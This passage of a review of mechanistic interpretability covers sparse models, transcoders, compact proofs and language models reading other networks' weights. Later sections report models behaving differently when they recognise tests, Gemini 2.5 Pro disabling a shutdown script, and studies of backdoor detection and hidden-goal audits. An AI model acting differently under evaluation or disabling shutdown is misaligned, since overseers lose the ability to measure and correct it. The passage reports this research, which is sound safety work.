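A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. Without the second condition, a function that is always true would pass.

The researchers divided their text into 12 slices. They wrote and selected the functions using one slice, then tested them on the others. The strictest measure, the robust rate, requires the average score over ten unseen slices to be high and clearly above what noise would produce.

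| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one unseen slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same text. Most of the dense model's apparent successes failed on new text, while nearly half of the sparse model's held up. Weights with a large effect on the loss passed more often, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models passed the robust test. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models, so the order is more reliable than any single percentage.

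This is a more direct test of input-independent description than the tasks, because nobody chooses a behaviour in advance. It also reveals details that a label for a whole neuron would leave out. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights correspond to different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits.

Each function predicts only when a weight matters, however, not what it then does or how it combines with others. Most functions check only the current token, and few look beyond two or three neighbouring ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that Python code of this kind can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the method may miss some weights that have a clear role. All the text came from similar sources, so the functions might fail on unusual prompts. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have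 no explanation that passes the test. The researchers add that the zero weights, about 99% of the model, need no explanation. This shortens the full list of explanations but doesn't help explain the model's behaviour, which comes entirely from the nonzero weights.

### Sparse connections in a replacement model

One can also leave the original model alone and require few connections in its substitute. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, tried this on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model. The replacement has a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs and a sparse autoencoder for the attention output at each layer. Every virtual weight $V$ between two features gets a mask $M$ of 0 or 1, and a later feature's activation depends only on the connections that the mask keeps:

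$$z_{later} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{earlier} (M \odot V)\, z_{earlier}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own mask. Training fits the masks along with the features, and penalises reconstruction errors and the number of connections. Two features are then connected either on every input or on none. An earlier method, Jacobian sparse autoencoders, only encourages each feature to have few strong influences at any one token, and these can differ from token to token.

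In principle this solves two of the problems with fixed weights. Connections between features that are never active together should disappear, because training penalizes connections and these don't improve the reconstruction. Inhibitory connections, which ERA and TWERA miss, can remain, because removing them would make the reconstruction worse. But the replacement still uses the original model's attention patterns, so it doesn't explain where the heads attend.

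Allowing more connections reduced the error, but it stayed high, partly because many features never became active. Even with no connections removed, errors in early layers accumulated in later ones. In the run that Drori examined, features had about 100 connections each. Some connections made sense. For example, a feature for biographies took input from features for words like "university". A feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 connections, most of them to features for "of" in different contexts. Feature splitting had produced many "of" features instead of one, replacing one connection with well over a hundred. Drori doubted that these circuits offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders, and expected a clear benefit only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

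A short list of connections could also describe the wrong mechanism, because cross-layer transcoders can collapse several steps into one. This may have happened in the Copenhagen example. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose algorithm is known. Drori added a penalty to keep the sparse replacement close to an ordinary transcoder. The penalty protects against new errors of this kind, but not against those the ordinary transcoder already makes.

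### What carries over to ordinary models

The readability of a sparse model's weights does not carry over to dense models. In the dense models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, almost no individual weight had an explanation that held up. The algorithms may carry over better. By reading a sparse model, Gao and colleagues discovered that long lists can cause it to make errors, and they found the same weakness in dense models of similar ability. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. A sparse model is therefore a reasonable source of guesses about a dense one, although two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

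To get a closer match, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the sparse model so that hybrids, which start the computation in one model and switch to the other, would reproduce the dense model's predictions. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they computed the change that would set the channel for quote type to its value for a single quote, and they used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect.

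Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers picked the channels by hand. The edits show that a direction found in the sparse model has roughly the expected effect in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes that direction through corresponding connections, which an input-independent description would need.

Other researchers make models sparse after ordinary training, which avoids most of the compute needed to train a sparse model from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, continued training models of up to 7 billion parameters until only about 0.4% of their attention connections remained, with no increase in the original loss. Circuits for specific tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges. However, these circuits describe the retrained model,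 and the original may have worked differently even though its loss was the same.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original weights. They approximate a dense matrix by the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few entries and writes to a few others. They fit the factors to a small sample of the model's activations. The method needed less than 1% as much data as transcoders to reach the same accuracy, and its circuits needed fewer edges at that accuracy. They applied it to one MLP matrix in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, the errors from the different matrices added up, so they had to retrain the nonzero values.

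Yan and colleagues' method is the most practical of the conversions, but it adds sparse connections to a model whose neurons and channels formed without pressure to have few connections. In a model trained to be sparse, the neurons and channels adapt to that pressure, which is why many of them come to stand for one thing. With Yan and colleagues' method, a unit may have only a few inputs and still be hard to interpret because each input is polysemantic. They also select circuits by task and set the remaining units to their averages, so a small circuit could be unfaithful in the same ways that Drori found.

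## How long a complete description must be and who could read it

Better units and sparser weights make each part of a description easier to read, but a large model still has a great many parts. This suggests a general argument against complete descriptions:

1. A language model stores a vast number of separate facts and rules of thumb.
2. A complete description has to mention every one of them.
3. An explanation has to be short enough for someone to understand.
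4. So no complete description of a language model explains it.

The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* traces a related objection, that a network's knowledge is a mass of meaningless numbers, to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1988. But the argument from size would hold even if every number had a clear label.

### Facts, rules and exceptions

The premise about facts and rules of thumb is mostly right. No general rule implies that the Colosseum is in Rome, so a model has to store that fact. Models also seem to do some arithmetic with many narrow heuristics. Even the one-layer language model had tens of millions of helpful connections. At ten seconds per label, a person would need about 42 working years to read the labels for the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder, not counting any time spent on connections.

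A complete description has to mention everything in one sense, but a reader doesn't necessarily have to read it all, because the description can have layers. The top layer might explain how the model retrieves a landmark's city and carries it to the last position, and an index below it might list 10,000 landmarks with their cities. A reader could understand the mechanism from the top layer and a few index entries, then look up others when needed.

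This works only if the landmarks share a mechanism, because otherwise there would be no general rule to put above the index. More likely, there is a rule with exceptions. If the rule holds for 9,900 landmarks, the description has to list the other 100, and finding them may mean checking all 10,000. This kind of checking revealed the 1986 cut-off in the head that links the two parts of a year.

A description can also be complete for a single mechanism, covering every input but leaving out the rest of the model. Its length would then depend on the mechanism's size, though it would still have to allow for anything the rest of the model might send to the mechanism. This was manageable for the quote circuit in the sparse model, whose main components had 41 connections to the rest of the model.

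The weakest premise is that an explanation has to be short. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, and programmers understand it without reading it all. They read the function they need and can usually trust that distant code won't affect it in unexpected ways. So a long description can explain a system if short parts of it answer particular questions.

A reader has less reason to trust that one part of a language model can be understood on its own, because all the components share the residual stream and more attention to one position leaves less for the others. Someone who reads only one part has to show that the unread parts don't change the answer.

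### Explanations as proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure how much work that takes. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP, a 32-dimensional residual stream and 8,320 parameters in total. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

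Their proofs have two parts. One is a computation that takes a model's weights and returns a number $b$. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any model with this architecture,

$$b \le \text{accuracy over all possible inputs}$$

A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation, and the proof is tight if the bound $b$ is close to the true accuracy. At one extreme, a proof can always return 0, which requires no computation but gives no information about the model. At the other, it can run the model on all $64^4$ = 16,777,216 sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ operations.

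Understanding the model makes proofs between these extremes possible. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 20 and 21, the head puts roughly three quarters of its attention on 21. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the sequence 30, 12, 50, 7, the largest number is 50 and the last is 7. If the model is right whenever 30 is the only other number present, and whenever 12 is, it must also be right when both are present. The proof therefore checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and assumes the worst order for each. "Sub-cubic" proofs use additional facts, such as that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last.

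| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The cruder bound is lower because it uses a separate worst case for each of two parts of a sum, even when both parts depend on the same number. The worst cases could require this number to be 10 in one part and 40 in the other, which no real input allows.

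The last column counts the values a reader would still have to look up after accepting the proof's assumptions about the model's structure. Running every sequence leaves about a billion values, one for each of 64 outputs on each sequence. The sub-cubic proof leaves about 8,000, roughly as many as the model has parameters. So the explanation greatly reduces the work of covering every input, but it leaves a list of numbers not much shorter than the list of weights. Like the layered description, it combines a short rule with a long index.

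A loose guarantee can also be a sign of a poor explanation. Some of the sub-cubic proofs treat the head's table of attention scores as a single pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores. Gross and colleagues found that these proofs gave tighter guarantees for models whose tables were closer to that pattern, even when the proofs were equally long. The method is stricter than ordinary ablation because it assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. VPD's adversarial masks have a similar purpose, but they test only the cases an optimiser finds.

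### Errors without a pattern

An explanation rarely matches the weights exactly, and a proof has to allow for the difference. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 according to the explanation, and 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, the terms usually add up to about 1 in either direction, which is too little to change the answer. In the worst case they add up to −10 and reverse it. A proof could rule this out by calculating the leftover terms for every input, but the explanation was meant to avoid that long calculation. If the terms had a pattern, the proof could use it to shorten the calculation.

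Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. The actual combined error was small, but the worst-case estimate was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. They avoided the problem by working with the combined table. For the direct path from the last number to the output, the guarantee was either 63% or 0.0003%, depending on how they bounded the leftovers.

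They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, that is a more serious obstacle than the number of facts, because an index of facts can at least be organised. Interference weights are a likely source of such errors in language models, and a proof about every input would have to show that these weights never combine to do harm.

One option is to give up worst-case guarantees and estimate the typical combined error. In the example above, the estimate would be about 1 instead of 10, which would allow much shorter arguments. But these arguments could fail on a prompt designed to make the errors add up rather than cancel.

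Gross and colleagues also tested 604 models on lists of other lengths, but left models with MLPs and layer normalisation to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations of neural networks, cites two later papers on compact proofs, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It describes compact proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, whatever its source. A proof also needs a formal definition of good performance, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but hard for most uses of language models.

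### Giving the weights to a language model

The argument from size assumes a human reader, but a machine could use a much longer description. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together determine what it does on every input, and asks why researchers don't simply train a model to turn weights into an interpretation. At the time, much of the work in this direction recovered only facts such as a network's training settings or test performance.

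On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of weight-space programming*, a blog post about what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do with the weights of other networks. In some tests, Astra was given only the raw weights, printed as rows of numbers. Without tools, it named the video game that each of four small networks had learned to play. It also identified whether each of three image generators, with 23,824 weights each, drew circles, squares or triangles. It failed to tell which of two versions of the language model Gemma 3 270M had learned to agree with whatever the user suggests. It succeeded on all three pairs of models once it could look at their attention patterns on prompts it wrote itself.

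The best-known result needed code and repeated runs. The small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and Astra found and edited a direction in two layers that was involved in this repetition. According to *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news report, Astra worked in a Python environment and studied the model's answers to practice problems. It changed 131,072 of the model's roughly 800 million weights, and the model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the business magazine Инк, which attributes the gain mainly to stopping the repetition rather than to new knowledge.

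The same approach gave no significant gain on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. Its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from one fault that a local edit could fix. We would expect this if most of a model's competence consists of many separate parts. Astra could repair a fault with a local cause without a description of the whole model.

Critics soon disputed how much of this was reading. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, summarise four objections. Honnibal argued that the post's headline combined two abilities, reading a small network unaided and analysing a larger one with code. Goedecke argued that simple inspection could match the small-network results. Toledo objected that the mathematics score started from a weak baseline setting, and Singh found that reading raw weights did little to help predict an edit's effect. However, researchers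 at the Alan Turing Institute reproduced the identification of games and found that accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights within each matrix, so the answers do depend on the weights.

### Reading and recognising

A model can use a network's weights to answer a question about it without understanding the whole network. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Subham Kundu repeated the MIT experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks. Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts and recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. It had to read the weights to find which bytes of the console's memory each game-playing network relied on. For Pong and Breakout, it then recalled what those bytes represent from published lists. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but knew no list that fitted them, and all its answers were wrong.

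Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, got similarly mixed results with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude correctly worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos, it told the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the vehicle group but named the classes in their usual order, so every pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a highly accurate satellite-image classifier for an animal-photo classifier, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

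By its own account, Claude read the first and last layers closely and only sampled those in between. This is a serious gap, because a circuit description has to explain the middle layers. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and doesn't claim to refute the MIT results.

The result most like a circuit description came from Kundu's experiment, in which the solver gets only a language model's middle layers and may not run them. Claude, as the solver, could use Python and worked on three character-level models with 7.1 million weights each. It multiplied out the QK and OV matrices of each head, and in all 15 runs its list included the head that copies repeated text. It sometimes also listed heads that barely copy repeated text. When Kundu asked what language each model was trained on, Claude answered "English" every time, although one model was trained on Python code and another on romanised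 Japanese.

Kundu also repeated the edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B with Claude, which raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. Claude changed different weights from Astra, and its edits made token choice more random and altered the scores of "Wait" and of the token that ends the model's reasoning. The extra randomness alone accounts for about a third of the gain. Since two different edits reduce the same fault, a successful edit is weak evidence that whoever made it understood the original mechanism.

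### Whether seeing the weights helps

Liu and Yang tested the effect of tools directly. They trained networks to predict the risk of death in simulated patients, and planted a relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that rose once a laboratory value passed 6. Without tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six runs on networks with 3,457 weights. On the larger networks, it reported that it could not do the calculations it had planned and instead described the network's behaviour around one typical patient.

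Astra succeeded in all 39 runs with a calculator, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when it had no access to the weights and the calculator returned only the network's predictions.

That conclusion may not extend to language models. The clinical networks were smooth functions of at most 20 inputs, so a few well-chosen tests show most of what they do. A language model might behave differently on one exact sequence of tokens, and any feasible number of tests would probably not find that sequence. Reading the weights is more valuable in that case, but Liu and Yang did not test such a case.

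Their results also show that a thorough reader can report effects that may not matter. On networks with no planted relationship, Astra with a calculator listed three to eight "unexpected" effects in each run, which were real but small irregularities in the networks. A complete description of a large model would contain an enormous number of these, so even a fast reader needs a way to decide which ones matter.

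The networks in these studies were tiny by the standards of language models:

| Network | Weights | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical prediction (Liu and Yang) | 353 | Weights only | Relationship found in 12 of 12 runs |
| Clinical prediction (Liu and Yang) | 3,457 | Weights only | Relationship found in 4 of 6 runs |
| Atari players (*Same Fix, Different Weights*) | 13,586 | Weights only | Right game in 14 of 20 attempts |
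| Image generators (*Same Fix, Different Weights*) | 28,000 | Weights only | Right shape in 9 of 15 attempts |
| Image classifiers (Ahmed) | About 125,000 | Weights only | Groups of outputs found, classes often misnamed |
| Character-level models (*Same Fix, Different Weights*) | 7.1 million | Weights and Python | Copying head found in 15 of 15 runs, language in 5 of 15 |

Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). In the most compact format Kundu tried, an Atari network's 13,586 weights took up about 36,000 tokens. At that rate, even Pythia-70m's weights would take up more than 180 million tokens, so anyone reading a real language model's weights would need code to select and combine them. In the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Oxford researcher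 Fazl Barez suggests that Astra probably developed its abilities because it was trained on earlier human-led experiments of this kind.

### Training a reader

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model specifically to read the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. They first taught it to predict a transformer's output from its weights and an input. When the model had to compute a whole MLP step at once, its accuracy stopped at 45%, the same score as ignoring the MLP's weights. It reached 99% on new transformers when it calculated one matrix product at a time and ordinary code combined the results.

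They then trained a reader to answer fixed questions about unusual patterns in the weights. None of its training examples had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. They tested it on 100 new transformers, half of which had a backdoor. For the most straightforward kind, the reader gave a transformer with a backdoor a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93% of the time. Across four kinds, including some designed to escape detection, the figure was 81%. A simple statistic did slightly better than the reader on the kind of backdoor it suited, but worse than chance on a fainter version, where the reader scored 77%.

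This is a promising form of input-independent evidence because the reader works without the trigger. It detects signs of a backdoor, but doesn't explain how the backdoor works. At a setting that catches 94% of the straightforward backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean transformers, so among 1,000 models of which ten had such a backdoor, it would catch about nine and wrongly flag 198. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding every weight into the reader would become impractical for models with more than a few million parameters.

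More computing power won't settle every question about a network's behaviour either. The post *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection* notes that finding the input that maximises an MLP's output is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Networks from ordinary training may be easier to analyse than the worst case, but neither human nor machine readers can assume that they are.

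People would also need a way to check a machine reader's explanation. Compact proofs could help, because a computer can check a proof that is too long for a person to follow. The proof's guarantee would show how much of the model's performance the explanation accounts for. Errors without a pattern would still weaken that guarantee. Even for a model with only 8,320 parameters, the accuracy guaranteed by the cubic proof was about 5 percentage points below the model's actual accuracy, and the sub-cubic proof's was about 30 points below.

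## What studies of a narrow domain can and cannot deliver

Most people who examine a model want to know something narrower than how it computes everything, such as how it adds two numbers or why it refused a harmless request. The argument for studying one domain at a time goes as follows:

1. On inputs from a restricted domain, few of a model's features are active.
2. Most of the misleading connections in the weights involve a feature that is inactive there, so they drop out.
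3. The connections that remain hold on every input in the domain.
4. Many practical questions concern only one domain.

If this is right, researchers can often get what they need without an input-independent description. The best evidence is Ameisen and colleagues' study of addition.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and drew an attribution graph for its answer, 95. The graph begins with features for the two numbers. Some respond to a number's last digit, some to the exact number and some to its approximate size. Three paths then run in parallel. One computes the sum's last digit, and the other two estimate its size, one with low precision and one with moderate precision. The size paths lead to features for a sum of around 92, and the digit path leads to features for a sum ending in 5. The paths together favour the right answer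 because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The digit path depends on the feature for a final 6 plus a final 9, the intermediate step that addition requires. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup-table feature because it acts like one entry in an addition table. The fixed weights contain its connections to earlier and later features. Suppose a final 6 in the first number adds 1 to the feature's input, a final 9 in the second adds 1, and the bias is −1.5. The input is then 0.5 with both digits present and −0.5 with only one, so the feature is active only when both are present. A later feature can then detect sums ending in 5 by adding up the lookup features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and so on.

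Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last layers. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", many rough rules that each make some answers more likely. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules and could also see how they feed into one another.

To test the graph, they set groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the last-digit feature for either number shut down the digit path and left the size path mostly intact. When they suppressed the feature for a final 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results therefore support the separation between the paths better than they support any account of the exact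 digits.

### From one sum to ten thousand

One graph covers one sum, so the researchers also studied all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept every feature that was active on at least 10 of these prompts and looked at the fixed weights between those features. In their smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features met this kind of test. That model's largest transcoder has 10 million features, so if the 2,931 came from it, they are about 0.03% of the total. They form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with 50 trillion for the whole transcoder.

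Most of the connections in the restricted graph made sense. Features for the numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed features for the sum, which feed the answer. The circuit for 36+59 was one case of this pattern. The same kind of fixed weights had looked mostly meaningless across all text, so restricting the domain removes a lot of interference.

The filter doesn't remove all of the noise. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 and one for 2 and 3 both pass it, but they are never active on the same sum, so a connection between them could still be noise. The filter can also remove too much. If something about sums in general kept a feature inactive on all 10,000 prompts, the graph would omit both the feature and the connection that suppresses it, much as TWERA does. A feature active on nine sums or fewer would also be missing, even if it stored the answers to exactly those sums.

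The remaining connections hold throughout the domain in the replacement model, where the weights are fixed. For Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, the interventions described above cover only one sum. The graph also omits the attention heads that bring the two numbers to the equals sign.

On a domain this small, anyone can run the model on every prompt to see its answers and list its mistakes. A circuit adds an explanation of how the model computes those answers. It may also predict what the model does outside the domain, for example on three-digit numbers or sums written in words, but the 10,000 prompts don't test those predictions.

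Even complete data on a domain may be consistent with more than one description. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, started from how models represent numbers and found a few directions that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those directions preserves much of a model's performance, which is consistent with an algorithm that calculates with each remainder separately and combines the results. The transcoder features found by Ameisen and colleagues look like high- and low-precision versions of this method, but some important ones, such as a feature for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a description in terms of remainders. Ameisen and colleagues don't claim that their features are the simplest way to divide up the computation.

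### Labels that went wrong, and a domain without edges

The addition study also provides a rare check on feature labels. Ameisen and colleagues compared their labels with plots of each feature's activity over all the sums and found numerous mistakes in labels based only on texts that activate the feature. They had labeled a lookup feature for 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 tended to come next. They had trouble distinguishing features that track size at different precisions. Some features had looked specific to a few inputs only because those inputs were common in the dataset.

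This supports narrow studies, since restricting the domain corrected labels that came from broad data. But the correction was possible because every input could be listed. The researchers expect the problem to be much worse for features related to refusal, which come in dozens of gradations and have no such grid of inputs on which to plot them.

Refusal is the other domain in which Ameisen and colleagues read something useful from the fixed weights. The companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, shows the connections from specific kinds of harm to the general "harmful request" features. A safety team could use this list of harms to choose what to test, for instance by trying requests from a category that seems to be missing. The list is not a specification of what the model refuses, because nobody can enumerate harmful requests, and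 the scrambled malware request showed that a refusal can begin in parts of the model that the transcoder fails to capture. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that their "harmful request" label covers features with several specialised roles.

### What broader text can overturn

Christopher Olah of Anthropic, the co-author who replied to Shlegeris's post about skip-trigrams, made a more general case against explanations tied to narrow data. His main concern is whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those researchers have studied, and he worries much more about explanations that hold only on a narrow distribution than about general ones that are incomplete.

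Olah's reason is superposition. A real model probably has many circuits overlapping with the one under study, and most of them stay inactive on a narrow dataset. Broader text may activate them, and the original account may then be misleading as well as incomplete. Olah had seen something like this in Anthropic's early days, when he studied how language models do arithmetic. He looked only at arithmetic expressions and quickly found interesting patterns. When he went back to the full training distribution, he found that the components he thought he understood were also doing other things, which were often their main role.

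Olah describes this as a very casual investigation, and it predates transcoders. Transcoder features are less likely than whole heads or neurons to have several unrelated jobs, so the later study of addition is more reliable. But it still relies on features from an imperfect substitute. Olah's experience is a good reason to check what any component does on ordinary text before naming it.

He also distinguishes a component with several functions from one with a single function that a researcher has described badly. Suppose someone labels a neuron a golden retriever detector and later finds that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds. The label was wrong, but a better one could replace it. If the neuron also responded to something unrelated to dogs, no single label would describe it accurately. Narrow data can hide either problem, though a wrong label is usually easier to fix.

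Olah doesn't object to using data. Someone reverse engineering an ordinary program would want to see traces of it running, and data can separate behaviour that training rewarded from accidents. But he thinks a general description should come first, because one can then specialise it. For example, a full table of a head's attention scores and a list of the tokens that occur in Python code are enough to work out which of those tokens receive the most attention. A list of only the most attended tokens in Python code doesn't give the scores, so it is little help with other text.

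A researcher might prefer to study a toy model trained only on the narrow task, because it leaves much less room for circuits that the data never activates. The drawback is that this avoids superposition, and a toy model's circuits may not resemble those of a large one.

A researcher at Redwood Research mostly agreed. He suggested that researchers should by default pick a distribution, train a model to do well on it and interpret that model. He doubted that indirect object identification in GPT-2 small was much more interesting than the same task in a model trained only for it. After skimming between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text, he thought the task in its exact form was not very central to what the model had learned. But he added that researchers should be able to explain strange behaviour that a real model shows in a narrow setting, and that the explanation will probably have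 to refer to the model's behaviour on broader data.

Toy models are good for finding out how a transformer could do something, and work on the sparse models has shown that such findings sometimes transfer. But we can't use a toy model trained only on correct behaviour to explain why a particular deployed model misbehaves, because the cause may lie in something else the deployed model learned.

### Measured benefits and simpler methods

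Marks, Rager and colleagues reported an early success with a narrow circuit in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses', using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier relied heavily on gender, so they traced which autoencoder features it used, judged by hand which concerned gender, and switched those off. On balanced data, its accuracy at identifying the profession rose from about 62% to 88%, and to 93% after retraining. Training on balanced data from the start also gave about 93%, so the method is useful mainly when no balanced data exists.

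This application doesn't need a circuit that holds for every input. The researchers could measure the edited classifier on the data they cared about, and the result would have been just as good if some of their labels had been wrong on other inputs.

Later tests of autoencoder features were less favourable. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reports the results in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Using autoencoders to make models forget specific knowledge also went poorly. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether the model knows facts about a person. The team concluded that someone who already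 knows what to study should build a dataset for it rather than use an autoencoder.

The clearest recent benefit came from an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents awareness of being evaluated, and the measured rate rose to roughly 8%. This figure is far more informative than 0%, but it is rough because steering only partly removed the effect of test recognition, and changing a model's activations can affect other behaviour too.

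That result did not require a circuit, and autoencoder features did not beat the simple vector. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue that researchers should choose concrete tasks and test which method does best.

In another of the DeepMind team's cases, the researchers didn't have to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal and had been told it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and some models did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

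Hidden goals are harder to find this way, because a model may not write them down. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and others, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it without being told what it was. Autoencoder features helped them find it. Such exercises measure understanding directly, but a single goal added on purpose may be easier to find than a tendency that emerges from ordinary training.

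The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that kept repeating itself, was also narrow. Together, these cases support the claim that many useful questions are narrow, but they are weaker evidence that a circuit is the best way to answer them.

### Pragmatic goals and full reverse engineering

Members of the DeepMind team used to aim for a complete account of how networks compute. They now say that even a nearly complete account still feels far out of reach, and that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that he saw no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

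Their alternative is to choose a safety problem, define a proxy task that measures progress on it, and first try the methods that take the least effort. They argue that measures such as reconstruction error don't track this progress. An autoencoder with a lower error is presumably better, but nobody knows how low the error has to be for a given purpose. They are also wary of toy models and GPT-2 small, because findings there may not generalise to the most capable models. They disagree on this with Olah, who prefers toy models but also worries about explanations that fail to transfer.

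The team says more researchers should move towards concrete tasks, but not that work on full reverse engineering should stop. Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI paper on sparse models, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares narrow tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information and the overall picture can be misleading, whereas a debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change.

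Gao's evidence of progress is that a sparse model's circuits need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as indirect object identification, whose circuit in another model has 26 whole attention heads. He acknowledges that only the sparse model was built to be readable. He also says that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests of understanding researchers can think of, so they use weaker ones. His nearest goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1.

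One commenter on Gao's post questioned what full understanding could mean, since no person can keep every detail of a large model in mind, and someone who looks up only part of it can't rule out that the rest would change the answer. If a good but fallible argument is enough, the goal looks similar to the pragmatic one, and even that argument is difficult to make because models contain backup heads and heads that work against the others. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it may carry over better to future systems.

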